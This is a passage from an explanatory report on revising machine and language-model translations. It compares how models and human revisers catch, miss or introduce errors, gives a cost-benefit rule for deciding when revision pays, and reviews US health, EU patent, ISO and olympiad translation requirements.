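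They don't report how often a correction damaged text that had been right. The best clue is a second round of corrections in German, in which seven models could each revise the output of the first round. Five lowered the average score, one left it unchanged, and one raised it by 0.14. The largest drop was 1.86 points, from a model that had objected to only 5% of the segments. If both figures refer to the same segments, its few corrections must have done a lot of harm.

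*LangMark* (2025) shows the same problem in a much larger collection. It contains 206,983 segments of marketing text that a specialised translation system translated from English into seven languages and professional linguists then corrected. In many of the errors, the system chose the wrong sense of an ordinary word. In one German example, it translated a business "pitch" as the black substance made from tar.

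Eight language models from 2024 tried to make the same corrections using 20 similar examples. The chrF scores below measure how closely each result matches the linguists' version.

| Version | Japanese | Russian | German | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 70.2 | 68.9 | 81.3 | 89.4 |
| Corrected by GPT-4o | 73.9 | 69.7 | 81.4 | 89.2 |
| Corrected by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.1 | 68.6 | 78.4 | 86.5 |

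GPT-4o improved the text in six of the seven languages, though the gain in German was tiny. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised more of the segments that needed work, but it often changed segments that didn't, and its scores fell in all seven languages. *LangMark* gives no exact rate for these needless changes. Not all of them made the translation worse, since rewording a correct sentence lowers chrF even when the new version is also correct. The models did worst on short segments that needed correcting, so they may also do badly on captions and table headings.

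Many people ask a chatbot to check the translation it has just written. Wang and Wu cite earlier research in which language models often failed to find their own mistakes without outside feedback. Their own experiments don't test this for translation, because Opus 4.5 checked another model's work in both the one-stage and the two-stage version.

In the second round, Sonnet 4.5 checked text that it had corrected in the first. It flagged 31.8% of the segments, while the other six models flagged between 5% and 22%, and it was the only model whose second round raised the score. This hints that a model may be stricter with its own work, but Sonnet 4.5 may simply flag more segments in any text. A test would need two models to translate the same texts and then check both sets of translations, with human annotations to show which flagged segments contained real errors.

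## What human revisers correct and miss

Human revisers can look up a term in a published standard, reread a definition from ten pages earlier, or ask the author what a sentence means. They still miss many errors and, like models that correct translations, sometimes make good sentences worse.

### How revision works

Most revisers work in a program that shows the source and the machine translation side by side, one segment per row. They read the source segment, compare the translation with it and look up doubtful terms. Then they keep the translation, correct it or replace it with their own. Finally, they reread the whole translation to check that terms and cross-references are consistent.

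How much revisers change depends on the client's instructions. Light post-editing aims for a usable text with the right meaning, though some sentences may be clumsy. Full post-editing aims for the quality of a good human translation. In both cases the reviser should compare the translation with the source (bilingual revision) rather than read the translation alone (monolingual revision).

Suppose a manual says "Apply the adhesive to a dry surface and wait 24 hours before loading the shelf." This invented example shows what each kind of revision might do to a German translation:

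| Version | German text |
|---|---|
| Machine translation | Tragen Sie den Klebstoff auf die Oberfläche auf und warten Sie 24 Stunden, bevor Sie das Regal laden. |
| Monolingual revision | Tragen Sie den Klebstoff auf die Oberfläche auf und warten Sie 24 Stunden, bevor Sie das Regal beladen. |
| Light post-editing | Tragen Sie den Klebstoff auf eine trockene Oberfläche auf und warten Sie 24 Stunden, bevor Sie das Regal beladen. |
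| Full post-editing | Den Klebstoff auf eine trockene Fläche auftragen. Das Regal frühestens nach 24 Stunden beladen. |

A reviser who reads only the German will notice "laden", which sounds like charging a phone, and change it to "beladen". But the reviser can restore the missing "dry" only by comparing the translation with the source. In full post-editing, the reviser also uses the short infinitive sentences common in German manuals.

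Revisers can fail to read the source text even when it is on the screen. *BlAInded by Fluency* (Scourneau and De Faria Pires, 2026) cites earlier research in which translation students largely ignored the source unless they had to read it first. Those students left about half of the errors uncorrected.

### Subject experts and translators on the same texts

Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, tested how much subject knowledge helps revisers. They used three dedicated translation systems, DeepL, Systran and eTranslation, to translate English abstracts of language technology papers into French. Sixteen researchers in that field and four language specialists (translators, linguists, or teachers or students of translation) revised some of the translations. They had to produce text fit for a French journal, and none knew which system had translated it.

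The team had subject experts and language specialists revise 24 texts of about 150 words each, then marked the errors using the MQM weights 0, 1, 5 and 25. The average score rose from 61.7 to 87.2 when subject experts revised the text and to 77.9 when language specialists did.

| | Subject experts | Language specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty passages in the machine translation | 353 | 358 |
| Corrected properly | 255 (72%) | 194 (54%) |
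| Changed but still wrong | 30 (8%) | 33 (9%) |
| Left unchanged | 68 (19%) | 131 (37%) |
| Correct passages made wrong | 33 | 26 |
| Errors after revision | 131 | 190 |

When the experts changed a faulty passage, they corrected it 89% of the time, compared with 85% for the language specialists, who also noticed fewer errors. Many of these errors were in terminology. The raw translations had between 4.5 and 8.1 terminology errors per text, depending on the system, compared with 1.6 after the experts' revision and 2.6 after the language specialists'.

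The study probably overstates the value of subject knowledge, because the researchers mostly revised abstracts of their own papers. An author remembers what a sentence was supposed to say, which an expert revising someone else's paper would have to work out. There were also only four language specialists, so one careless reviser could have lowered the group's average. All the critical errors that remained after revision were in a single text revised by one of them. But one critical error lowers the score of a 150-word text by about 17 points and an average over 24 texts by only 0.7, so it would take about 13 such errors to explain the whole gap between the groups.

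Omissions were the third most common error in the experts' revised texts, but were not among the ten most common in any system's raw output. Perhaps the experts, who were revising translations of their own abstracts, missed gaps that the systems had left, or cut phrases they no longer thought necessary. Such cuts would be harmless in an abstract but not in a dosage leaflet.

These revisions barely changed the COMET score. Across all 337 revised abstracts, it rose by 0.8 points for the experts' revisions and 0.7 for the language specialists'. A publisher relying on COMET alone might have concluded that revision wasn't worth paying for.

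### Why fluent text is harder to revise

DeepL produced the best raw translations in the French study, but after revision Systran's were better, averaging 89.7 against 84.5. There were only about eight texts per system, so the difference could be chance. It may also reflect the types of errors each system made. About 90% of Systran's errors were in language and terminology, which a French reader can often spot without the English. About a quarter of DeepL's errors were in content, such as distorted meanings, which are harder to notice when the French reads well.

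Scourneau and De Faria Pires tested the effect of fluency more directly. They had GPT-5 translate a 594-word British editorial about the European Union into French twice. One prompt asked only for a translation, while the other also asked for varied vocabulary and natural French sentence structures. Two experienced translators marked the errors in both versions. Twelve Master's students in translation then revised the text, six on each version.

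| | Plain prompt | Prompt for idiomatic French |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the machine translation | 31 | 24 |
| Left unchanged, average | 49.2% | 70.8% |
| Corrected properly, average | 30.6% | 15.2% |

The idiomatic version started with seven fewer errors than the plain version, but after revision, an average of about 20 of its original errors still lacked a proper correction, compared with about 21 in the plain version.

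The editorial mentioned a war "that has horrified European populations". The idiomatic translation said the war had deeply shocked "les opinions publiques" (public opinion), leaving out "European". Three of the six students didn't restore the word. The French phrase is natural and complete, so a reader has no reason to check it.

But the plain version contained extra errors, and some of these may have been clumsy, word-for-word phrases that any French speaker would notice and fix. That would raise its correction rate even if the students checked both versions with equal care. The groups were also small, and individual students varied widely. Even so, four of the six students who revised the plain version left a smaller share of errors unchanged than anyone who revised the idiomatic one.

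An editorial isn't technical text, and the students had little training in revision. The result still matters for technical translation because newer models write more idiomatically, and their remaining errors are likely to read well. It is also a reason not to ask a chatbot to vary its wording for style in a manual, where readers often need the same term repeated.

### What professionals miss

Professional translators make serious mistakes too, as the faults in the MGSM problems show. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) measured how many errors professionals miss in revision. They had 42 translators revise biomedical abstracts and social media posts that NLLB, a dedicated translation system, had translated from English into Italian and Dutch. The team planted 13 critical errors in these drafts, for example by removing a negation or swapping two numbers.

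Some of the translators saw the plain text. Others saw it with automatic highlights on words the translation system had produced with low confidence, and these highlights covered all 13 planted errors. The table shows how often translators corrected some of these errors. Each column covers six translators.

| Planted error | Plain text | Highlighted text |
|---|---|---|
| Added text | 100% | 83% |
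| Wrong number | 67% | 83% |
| Wrong term | 67% | 83% |
| Verb with the opposite meaning | 67% | 67% |
| Negation removed | 50% | 33% |
| Numbers swapped | 17% | 33% |
| Wrong acronym (average of four errors) | 4% | 38% |
| All 13 errors | 44% | 60% |

Without highlights, the professionals corrected fewer than half of the planted errors, and only one in six noticed the swapped numbers. Highlights helped on average, but the professionals still left 40% of the errors uncorrected, even though the program had marked every one. One reason is that the program also marked a lot of other text, highlighting between 16% and 20% of the total. Several translators complained that the highlights were distracting and often marked correct words.

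Planted errors may be harder to find than natural ones because they were chosen to test the revisers' attention. On natural and planted errors together, the professionals did better in Italian than in Dutch. In a sample of 148 segments, revision without highlights reduced major errors from 55 to 19 in Italian and from 39 to 24 in Dutch.

In *Beyond Human-Only* (Liu, Riley and colleagues, 2024), professional linguists revised GPT-4's German translations of 460 English paragraphs. The share of paragraphs without errors rose from 33.5% to 45.7%. But the share with five or more penalty points fell only from 26.5% to 23.3%, and the number of major errors fell by just 4.3%. The linguists mostly removed minor errors, although these were general texts and GPT-4's translations were already good.

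More revision didn't help much either. When the same team had professionals translate the paragraphs from scratch, one round of revision lowered the average penalty from 3.79 to 3.53, but after a second round by different linguists it rose to 3.70. For Chinese to English, the second round lowered the penalty slightly, from 1.91 to 1.82.

Revisers also seem to read human drafts less critically. They changed 68% of GPT-4's paragraphs but only 35% of human translators' paragraphs, even though the human ones had more errors. Liu and colleagues suggest that revisers are familiar with the patterns of human translations, so they notice the errors less. If so, errors may also become harder to notice as machine translations become more like human ones.

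### Changing what was right

Revisers can introduce an error whenever they change a correct sentence. The clearest case is in Mihalache and Varela Salinas's *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation* (2026). Twenty undergraduates had ChatGPT-4.5 translate a 127-word German news report about inflation into Spanish, then revised the translation, with instructions to compare it with the German.

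The published counts come from 12 of the students. Their ChatGPT versions contained 67 errors. The students corrected 37, left 23 and replaced seven with different errors. They also made 28 correct passages wrong, so the total fell only from 67 to 58.

The students corrected visible faults such as punctuation fairly well, but they fixed only three of ChatGPT's tense errors and left nine. German news reports often use a single past form where Spanish requires one of two, depending on the time period. A student who reads only the Spanish may find either form acceptable. The students had only intermediate German, so they may have missed some errors that a professional would catch.

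The other eight students have no recorded errors or changes, which the paper mainly interprets as flawless work. That is hard to believe, because the researchers also recorded successful corrections, and these students had started from nearly the same ChatGPT text. Mihalache and Varela Salinas acknowledge that the students may have accepted it without much checking.

The French and Spanish studies both show how often a change to a correct passage does harm.

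| Revisers | Correct passages changed | Made wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Subject experts, English to French | 132 | 33 (25%) |
| Language specialists, English to French | 75 | 26 (35%) |
| Students, German to Spanish | 65 | 28 (43%) |

The remaining changes replaced one correct wording with another. They take time and may please the client, but they don't remove errors. The experts changed correct passages most often and still produced the best texts, so heavy editing isn't always a bad sign. It helps most when the reviser knows the subject.

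Some revisers edit many passages that are already accurate but miss few errors. For *skLEP* (2025), a set of Slovak language tests built partly by machine translation, annotators checked 30 passages that a native speaker had edited and 30 that the speaker had left alone. They judged that 16 of the edited passages had been accurate before the edits. Only one of the unedited passages needed a correction, for a missing capital letter.

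Highlighting possible errors can encourage revisers to make unnecessary changes. In the study by Sarti and colleagues, Italian translators who worked without highlights changed 5% of the text and left an average of 19 major errors. Those who saw highlights from an error-marking program changed 16% and left an average of 28. Each group had only three translators, so the difference in errors may be due to the individuals, but the extra editing didn't guarantee a better text.

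### How long revision takes

Revision is usually faster than translating from scratch, but the time saved varies. *Machine translation for language access in government settings* describes an experiment with 27 professional translators and English legal documents for the public. Revising Spanish output from GPT-4, DeepL or Google Translate took significantly less time than translating from scratch, and the overall quality was similar. GPT-4 had higher quality scores than the two older services.

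Terribile, writing for the Chartered Institute of Linguists, warns that revision doesn't always save time. In her data, the number of characters revisers changed was only weakly related to their speed. A reviser may spend ten minutes confirming that a term is right and then change nothing, while retyping a clumsy sentence takes seconds. Some agencies nevertheless base pay on the amount of editing. Terribile considers this unfair and says it may tempt revisers to make needless changes.

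HTER, the number of edits relative to the length of the text, has the same limitation as a measure of work. In the French study, it averaged between 7 and 11 edits per 100 words for the language specialists and between 14 and 24 for the experts, depending on the system. The experts didn't necessarily spend twice as long. Minder and colleagues recorded the time but didn't use it, because they couldn't tell whether people had taken breaks.

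The professionals who translated from English into Italian and Dutch differed greatly in speed. The fastest Dutch translators worked through more than 300 characters of source text a minute, or roughly 50 words. Highlights had no consistent effect on speed. Of the translators who saw them, two-thirds were slower on highlighted biomedical abstracts than in their own work on unmarked text, some taking twice as long, but two-thirds were faster on highlighted social media posts. Sarti and colleagues suspect that translators stop to check a highlighted medical term but can quickly fix a clumsy phrase in a post.

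The study found no clear link between a translator's speed and the improvement in quality. Extra time may not help much if the reviser doesn't know what to look for. The students revising the British editorial had 110 minutes for fewer than 600 words, but left at least half of the errors unchanged.

### Can a second model replace the reviser?

If human revisers miss this much, a second language model might do as well as they do. The best evidence comes from *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (Kim and Kim, 2026), in which GPT-4o-mini revised machine translations from English into Korean. Three professional translators then ranked five versions of each of 886 segments, with 1 as the best rank. The model's revisions averaged 2.22 when it saw the whole document and 2.39 when it saw one segment at a time. Revisions by professionals averaged 2.58.

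Kim and Kim describe the model and the professionals as equally good. But they treat a difference of more than 0.19 as significant, and by that threshold the model outperformed the professionals when it had the whole document, which is impressive for a small model from 2024.

But the ranking shows which version people preferred, not how many errors were left. As the "European" example shows, a version with an omission can read better than a complete one. The texts were news, fiction and social media posts, which have few terms that an expert would need to check. Kim and Kim also found that the model made little use of the rest of the document to correct errors, although a technical reviser depends on that context to keep terms consistent.

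The main argument for keeping human revisers is that people and models may miss different errors. Liu and colleagues compared professional revisers with a correction method based on Gemini 1.0 Ultra. For English-to-German translation, they reported average penalties, where lower is better.

| Draft | Before revision | Revised by a person | Revised by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 3.79 | 3.53 | 2.76 |
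| GPT-4 translation | 3.30 | 2.98 | 3.36 |

Gemini greatly improved the human drafts but not GPT-4's. Human revisers improved GPT-4's drafts slightly more than the human ones. The pattern was weaker in Chinese-to-English translation, where Gemini also improved the best machine translations. Both models are now old, and a current one might find many more of GPT-4's errors. Still, the result suggests that revision is more useful when the reviser works differently from the translator.

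Models and people edit differently. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) reports that models changed between 87% and 99% of the segments in human drafts, while a human reviser changed 52%. The models tended to rewrite free translations and leave very literal ones alone. The human reviser was slightly more likely to change literal translations, but the correlation (0.03) was so weak that it would make little practical difference.

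*What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026), a study of literary texts, found that DeepSeek-V3 changed between 21% and 25% of the words when revising a draft. The model's confidence in a word during translation was almost unrelated to whether it later changed that word. The paper concludes that models polish the whole text instead of finding and fixing individual problems. That is plausible, but the test doesn't show how many real errors the model missed, because a model can have high confidence in a wrong word and low confidence in a right one.

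In the marketing texts of *LangMark*, even the models that edited most made fewer edits than the human linguists, perhaps because the examples of human corrections in their prompts led them to change less.

A second model may be almost useless for revising translations in languages with little training data. *Confident but Wrong* (2026) tested automatic revision of translations from English into Sinhala, Sri Lanka's most widely spoken language. Google's Gemma mostly copied the draft and had a success rate of 4.0%. A small version of NLLB changed more of the draft but had a success rate of 2.5%.

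No study described here has a person and a strong 2026 model revise the same technical text and then compares the errors each missed, so it is unclear how many more errors they would correct together. The language specialists in the French study corrected 54% of the faulty passages, and GPT-5.2 found 44% of the errors in DeepL's translations of test questions. If the two missed errors independently, and the reviser corrected everything the model found, a rough calculation puts their combined figure at about 74%. If the model found only errors the person would have corrected anyway, the figure would stay at 54%. Professionals left 40% of the planted errors uncorrected even when a program had highlighted every one, which suggests that the real gain would be smaller than the 74% figure implies.

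## Deciding which translations need human revision

Revision takes time and leaves some errors in place, so it isn't worth doing for every text. A simple calculation shows when it pays. It needs four quantities:

- p, the chance that a translation contains a content error
- d, the share of such errors that a reviser corrects
- L, the loss if an error stays in the text
- c, the cost of revision

On average, revision prevents a loss of p × d × L, so it is worth doing when

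p × d × L > c

L and c must be in the same unit. The examples here use hours of people's time.

### A worked example with mathematics problems

PolyMath's revisers corrected about eight problems an hour, so c is 1/8 hour. Subject experts in the English–French study corrected 72% of faulty passages, so d is 0.72. For p, take 0.20, the highest rate of content errors that PolyMath reports for GPT-4o's Swahili, and 0.008, the middle of its range for French. Dividing c by p × d gives the loss at which revision starts to pay:

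- Swahili: 0.125 ÷ (0.20 × 0.72) ≈ 0.9 hours
- French: 0.125 ÷ (0.008 × 0.72) ≈ 22 hours

If a faulty problem wastes ten minutes of each student's time, revising the Swahili version is worthwhile if at least six students will use it, while the French version needs about 130. The total time lost grows with the number of readers but the effort of revision doesn't, so a widely used text can be worth revising even if errors are rare.

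These figures only illustrate the method, because the inputs come from different studies and older systems. PolyMath's error rates include some harmless wrong terms. The correction rate comes from research abstracts and is measured per passage, not per whole problem. Anyone using the rule needs an error rate for their own model, language and type of text.

The result also depends on the reviser. The table shows the break-even loss for the subject experts and for the language specialists in the same study, who corrected 54% of faulty passages. The last column also assumes that the subject expert introduces a new error into one problem in 200, which is an invented figure. If h is the share of problems that gain a new error, and a new error causes the same loss as an old one, the condition becomes (p × d − h) × L > c.

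| Language | Subject expert | Language specialist | Subject expert who damages 1 in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili (p = 0.20) | 0.9 hours | 1.2 hours | 0.9 hours |
| French (p = 0.008) | 22 hours | 29 hours | 164 hours |

The errors a reviser occasionally introduces hardly matter in Swahili, where there are many existing errors to correct, but in French, where there are fewer, the new errors cancel out most of the benefit of revision. Avoiding needless changes therefore becomes more important as models improve.

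A low error rate per problem can still add up over a whole exam. If errors are independent, a six-problem paper has a 26% chance (0.80⁶) of being error-free in Swahili and a 95% chance (0.992⁶) in French. One revision by the subject expert would raise these chances to 71% and 99%, ignoring any new errors. In practice, errors tend to cluster, because a model that mistranslates a term in one problem will probably do so in the next. More papers would then be error-free than this calculation gives, but the faulty ones would have several errors.

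### Revising only part of a text

The same rule can also apply to each passage of a document. In a manual, the loss from an error is highest in warnings, limits, doses and conditions, and in definitions that later sections rely on. Errors are more likely in very short segments, such as headings, and in passages with unfamiliar terms. A reviser should also see the text around each selected passage, to keep terms consistent.

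A program can also select passages for revision. Suppose 100 of 1,000 translated problems contain one error each, and a program finds the faulty ones about as well as GPT-5.2 did in DeepL's translations of test questions. It would flag 44 of the faulty problems and 16 good ones.

| Problems | Number | With errors | Time to revise | Errors corrected | Revision pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
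| Flagged | 60 | 44 | 7.5 hours | 32 | 14 minutes |
| Not flagged | 940 | 56 | 117.5 hours | 40 | 2.9 hours |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 125 hours | 72 | 1.7 hours |

Revising only the flagged problems takes 6% of the time and corrects 32% of the errors. This is the best choice if each uncorrected error wastes an hour, but it leaves 68 errors, including 56 that no reviser has seen. If each uncorrected error wastes ten hours, someone should revise all 1,000 problems, using the flags only to decide where to start. The table is based on the assumption that revisers are equally good at correcting flagged and unflagged errors. They may do worse on the unflagged ones if those are also hard for people to notice.

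A publisher who revises only flagged text never finds out what the program misses, so it's worth checking a random sample of the rest. The sample can't be very small. In this example, a reviser who checked 50 unflagged problems would find two errors on average but have an 11% chance of finding none.

Sampling can also show whether a whole batch needs revision. If a reviser finds no errors in n randomly chosen problems, the rate of errors the reviser would find in the whole batch, p × d, could still be as high as 3 ÷ n (the 95% upper confidence limit). Skipping revision makes sense if p × d is below c ÷ L, so an error-free sample must contain at least 3L ÷ c problems to justify it. At c hours per problem, checking that many takes 3L hours.

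If an error wastes two hours, the sample needs 48 problems and takes six hours to check, which is reasonable for a batch of thousands. If an error wastes 22 hours, the sample needs 528 problems and takes 66 hours, longer than the 47 hours one person would need to revise all 375 of PolyMath's harder problems in one language. Sampling is therefore a poor way to rule out rare errors that waste a lot of time. It also doesn't identify which of the unchecked problems are faulty, and the result may no longer hold if the model changes.

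### Health information in the United States

Lawmakers can't estimate p and L for every text, so legal rules use categories. Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act of 2010 bans discrimination in health programmes that receive money from the federal health department, HHS. The ban includes discrimination by national origin, which is why the rules cover language. HHS says they apply to hospitals that accept Medicare, doctors who receive Medicaid payments, and insurers on the public health insurance marketplaces, among others.

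In 2024, HHS issued a rule with a clause on machine translation. The current wording is in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, part of the government's online collection of federal regulations. A "qualified human translator" must review a machine translation in any of these cases:

- The text is critical to the rights, benefits or meaningful access of a person with limited English.
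- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

In terms of the decision rule, "critical" and "essential" texts have a high L, and "technical" texts are likely to have a high p. Since any one of the three is enough, a technical text needs review even if an error in it would do little harm. The clause has no exception for better models or for languages in which models rarely fail. It also sets no limit on the errors that may remain after review.

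HHS justified the rule in the Federal Register by arguing that machine translation still has "significant potential for error". One commenter on the draft rule described a state health department's website on which "the vaccine is not required" had become "the vaccine is not necessary" in Spanish. Some commenters wanted a person to check every machine translation, while insurers and other providers argued that machine translation could reduce costs. HHS required review only for the listed cases and recommended warning patients that other machine translations may contain errors.

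In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity, according to LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination*. The translation clause was still in the regulations on 20 July 2026.

### Patents in the European Union

A unitary patent is a single patent that covers the participating EU countries. The European Patent Office (EPO) grants it in English, French or German. *Council Regulation (EU) No 1260/2012* requires the owner to supply full translations in two situations.

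To register a patent for unitary protection during a transitional period, the owner must file a translation into English if the patent is in French or German, or into any other official EU language if it is in English. According to the EPO's *Translation arrangements and compensation scheme*, this translation is for information only and has no legal effect.

The other is a dispute, in which a company accused of infringing the patent can demand a translation into an official language of the country where it is based or where the alleged infringement took place. The court can also ask for a translation into the language of its proceedings. The patent owner pays for either translation.

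The regulation's preamble adds that translations in both situations "should not be carried out by automated means". The binding articles don't repeat this. In EU law, a preamble helps courts interpret the articles but doesn't create duties of its own, so the regulation does not strictly ban machine translation.

*A guide to the UPC and the UP*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, reports that the EPO in practice accepts the output of Patent Translate, its own machine translation service, when registering unitary protection, but that litigation may require a proper translation. The guide notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can decide whether this practice complies with the regulation. The practice fits the decision rule, because an error in a text without legal effect does much less harm than one in a lawsuit.

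According to the preamble, human translations were required at registration to spread technical knowledge and to help train the EPO's translation system. The requirement was therefore partly intended to make later human translations unnecessary. Six years after the regulation took effect, and every two years after that, an independent committee must assess whether good machine translation is available in all official EU languages. The duty to file a translation at registration ends after 12 years at the latest.

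The regulation has applied since the agreement on the Unified Patent Court took effect. Boult Wade Tennant's *Two years down, five years to go* gives that date as 1 June 2023. The first assessment is therefore due in June 2029, and the duty ends by June 2035. The right to demand a translation in a dispute has no end date.

### The standard for translation companies

The international standard ISO 18587 (ISO, 2017) sets requirements for full post-editing and for the skills of post-editors. The revised text must be comparable to a human translation. The standard covers light post-editing only in a non-binding annex.

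The standard is voluntary. Crossley writes in *ISO 18587* that translation companies, freelancers and in-house departments can obtain certification to show clients that they follow the standard. A company with neither a certificate nor a contract that mentions the standard doesn't have to comply.

ISO 18587 requires the translation provider to have a process for deciding, with the client where appropriate, whether a text is suitable for machine translation followed by post-editing. It doesn't list texts that need revision. The factors it names are the translation system, the languages, the subject and the style. These affect the number of errors or the work of correcting them, but none concerns the harm an error could do.

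The standard requires human work on the grounds that no machine translation system produces output equal to human translation. That was a fair summary in 2017, but it is hard to defend as a general statement now that annotators have rated the best systems above human translations in several WMT language pairs, though few of those texts were technical.

ISO is revising the standard. DIN (2026), Germany's standards body, invited public comments on the draft from 11 September to 11 November 2026. The new title refers to "non-human translation output", which includes language model output. The table of contents published by DIN lists questions for judging whether a text is suitable, and annexes on light post-editing and automatic quality estimation. Crossley expects more emphasis on the client's requirements and on risk assessment, which would make possible harm part of the decision. The 2017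 edition remains the standard until ISO publishes the final version.

### Tasks at the international olympiads

The International Olympiad in Informatics has six tasks, three on each of two days, according to a paper in *Olympiads in Informatics*. The International Mathematical Olympiad follows the same pattern, so an error in one task can make contestants lose up to a sixth of their marks, and perhaps a medal. Even at the French error rate of 0.8% per problem, a six-problem paper has a 5% chance of containing an error, which is too high for a contest participants may enter only once.

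At both contests, the leaders of the national teams have long translated the tasks from an official version. Zhong (2026), in *IOI 2026*, describes the Swiss leaders in Tashkent leaving to translate on the evening before the second contest day. Team leaders know the subject, which helps with terms such as "subarray" and "subsequence". But they work late and under time pressure, and they want their own students to do well, so a translation could contain a hint.

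Both olympiads have further checks. At the mathematics olympiad, leaders can read and challenge each other's translations, and the jury, made up mainly of these leaders, approves them. At the informatics olympiad, contestants can usually also consult the English version. Contestants at both events can ask about unclear tasks. A leader could use a language model for a first draft, but these checks would still be needed, because people make such mistakes too.

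### When compulsory revision does harm

The strongest argument against requiring revision is that it can leave readers with no translation at all. ISO 18587 acknowledges that machine translation lets clients have material translated that would otherwise stay untranslated. Even when a reviser is available, the wait can be long. Someone with four free hours a week would need about 12 weeks to revise PolyMath's 375 harder problems. If the students' exam is in six weeks, half of the translations would arrive too late.

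The decision rule compares a revised translation with an unrevised one, so it must be extended to cover having no translation. Let V be the value of a correct translation to its readers. On average, an unrevised translation is worth V − p × L, and a revised one V − p × (1 − d) × L − c. The table uses the Swahili figures (p = 0.20, d = 0.72, c = 1/8 hour) and assumes V = 1 hour.

| Loss from an error | No translation | Unrevised | Revised |
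|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 10 hours | 0 | −1.00 | 0.32 |
| 20 hours | 0 | −3.00 | −0.25 |

When an error would waste an hour, as it might in a practice exercise, revision adds so little that even a short delay would outweigh the gain. If no reviser is available, a strict rule requiring revision would deprive students of a useful text. When an error would waste ten hours, the unrevised translation does more harm than good, so the rule protects readers even if it leaves them with no translation. At 20 hours, the text needs a second check after revision or a translator who starts from scratch.

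A shortage of revisers therefore does not by itself justify publishing unrevised text. Revisers are often scarcest in the languages that models translate worst. Many of the translations from Dinka and Kanuri described earlier were invented, and a doctor who relies on such a translation could be worse off than one who knows that no translation is available.

The US health rule allows some flexibility in urgent cases. In HHS's example, an ambulance worker who has no other language help may use machine translation while someone finds a qualified interpreter. A qualified human translator must then check the translation as soon as practicable. Using machine translation first and checking it later, with a clear warning to readers, would also suit practice exercises or software documentation, where a later correction can undo most of the damage. It is much less suitable for a dosage leaflet, because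 a patient may have taken the wrong dose before anyone checks the text.
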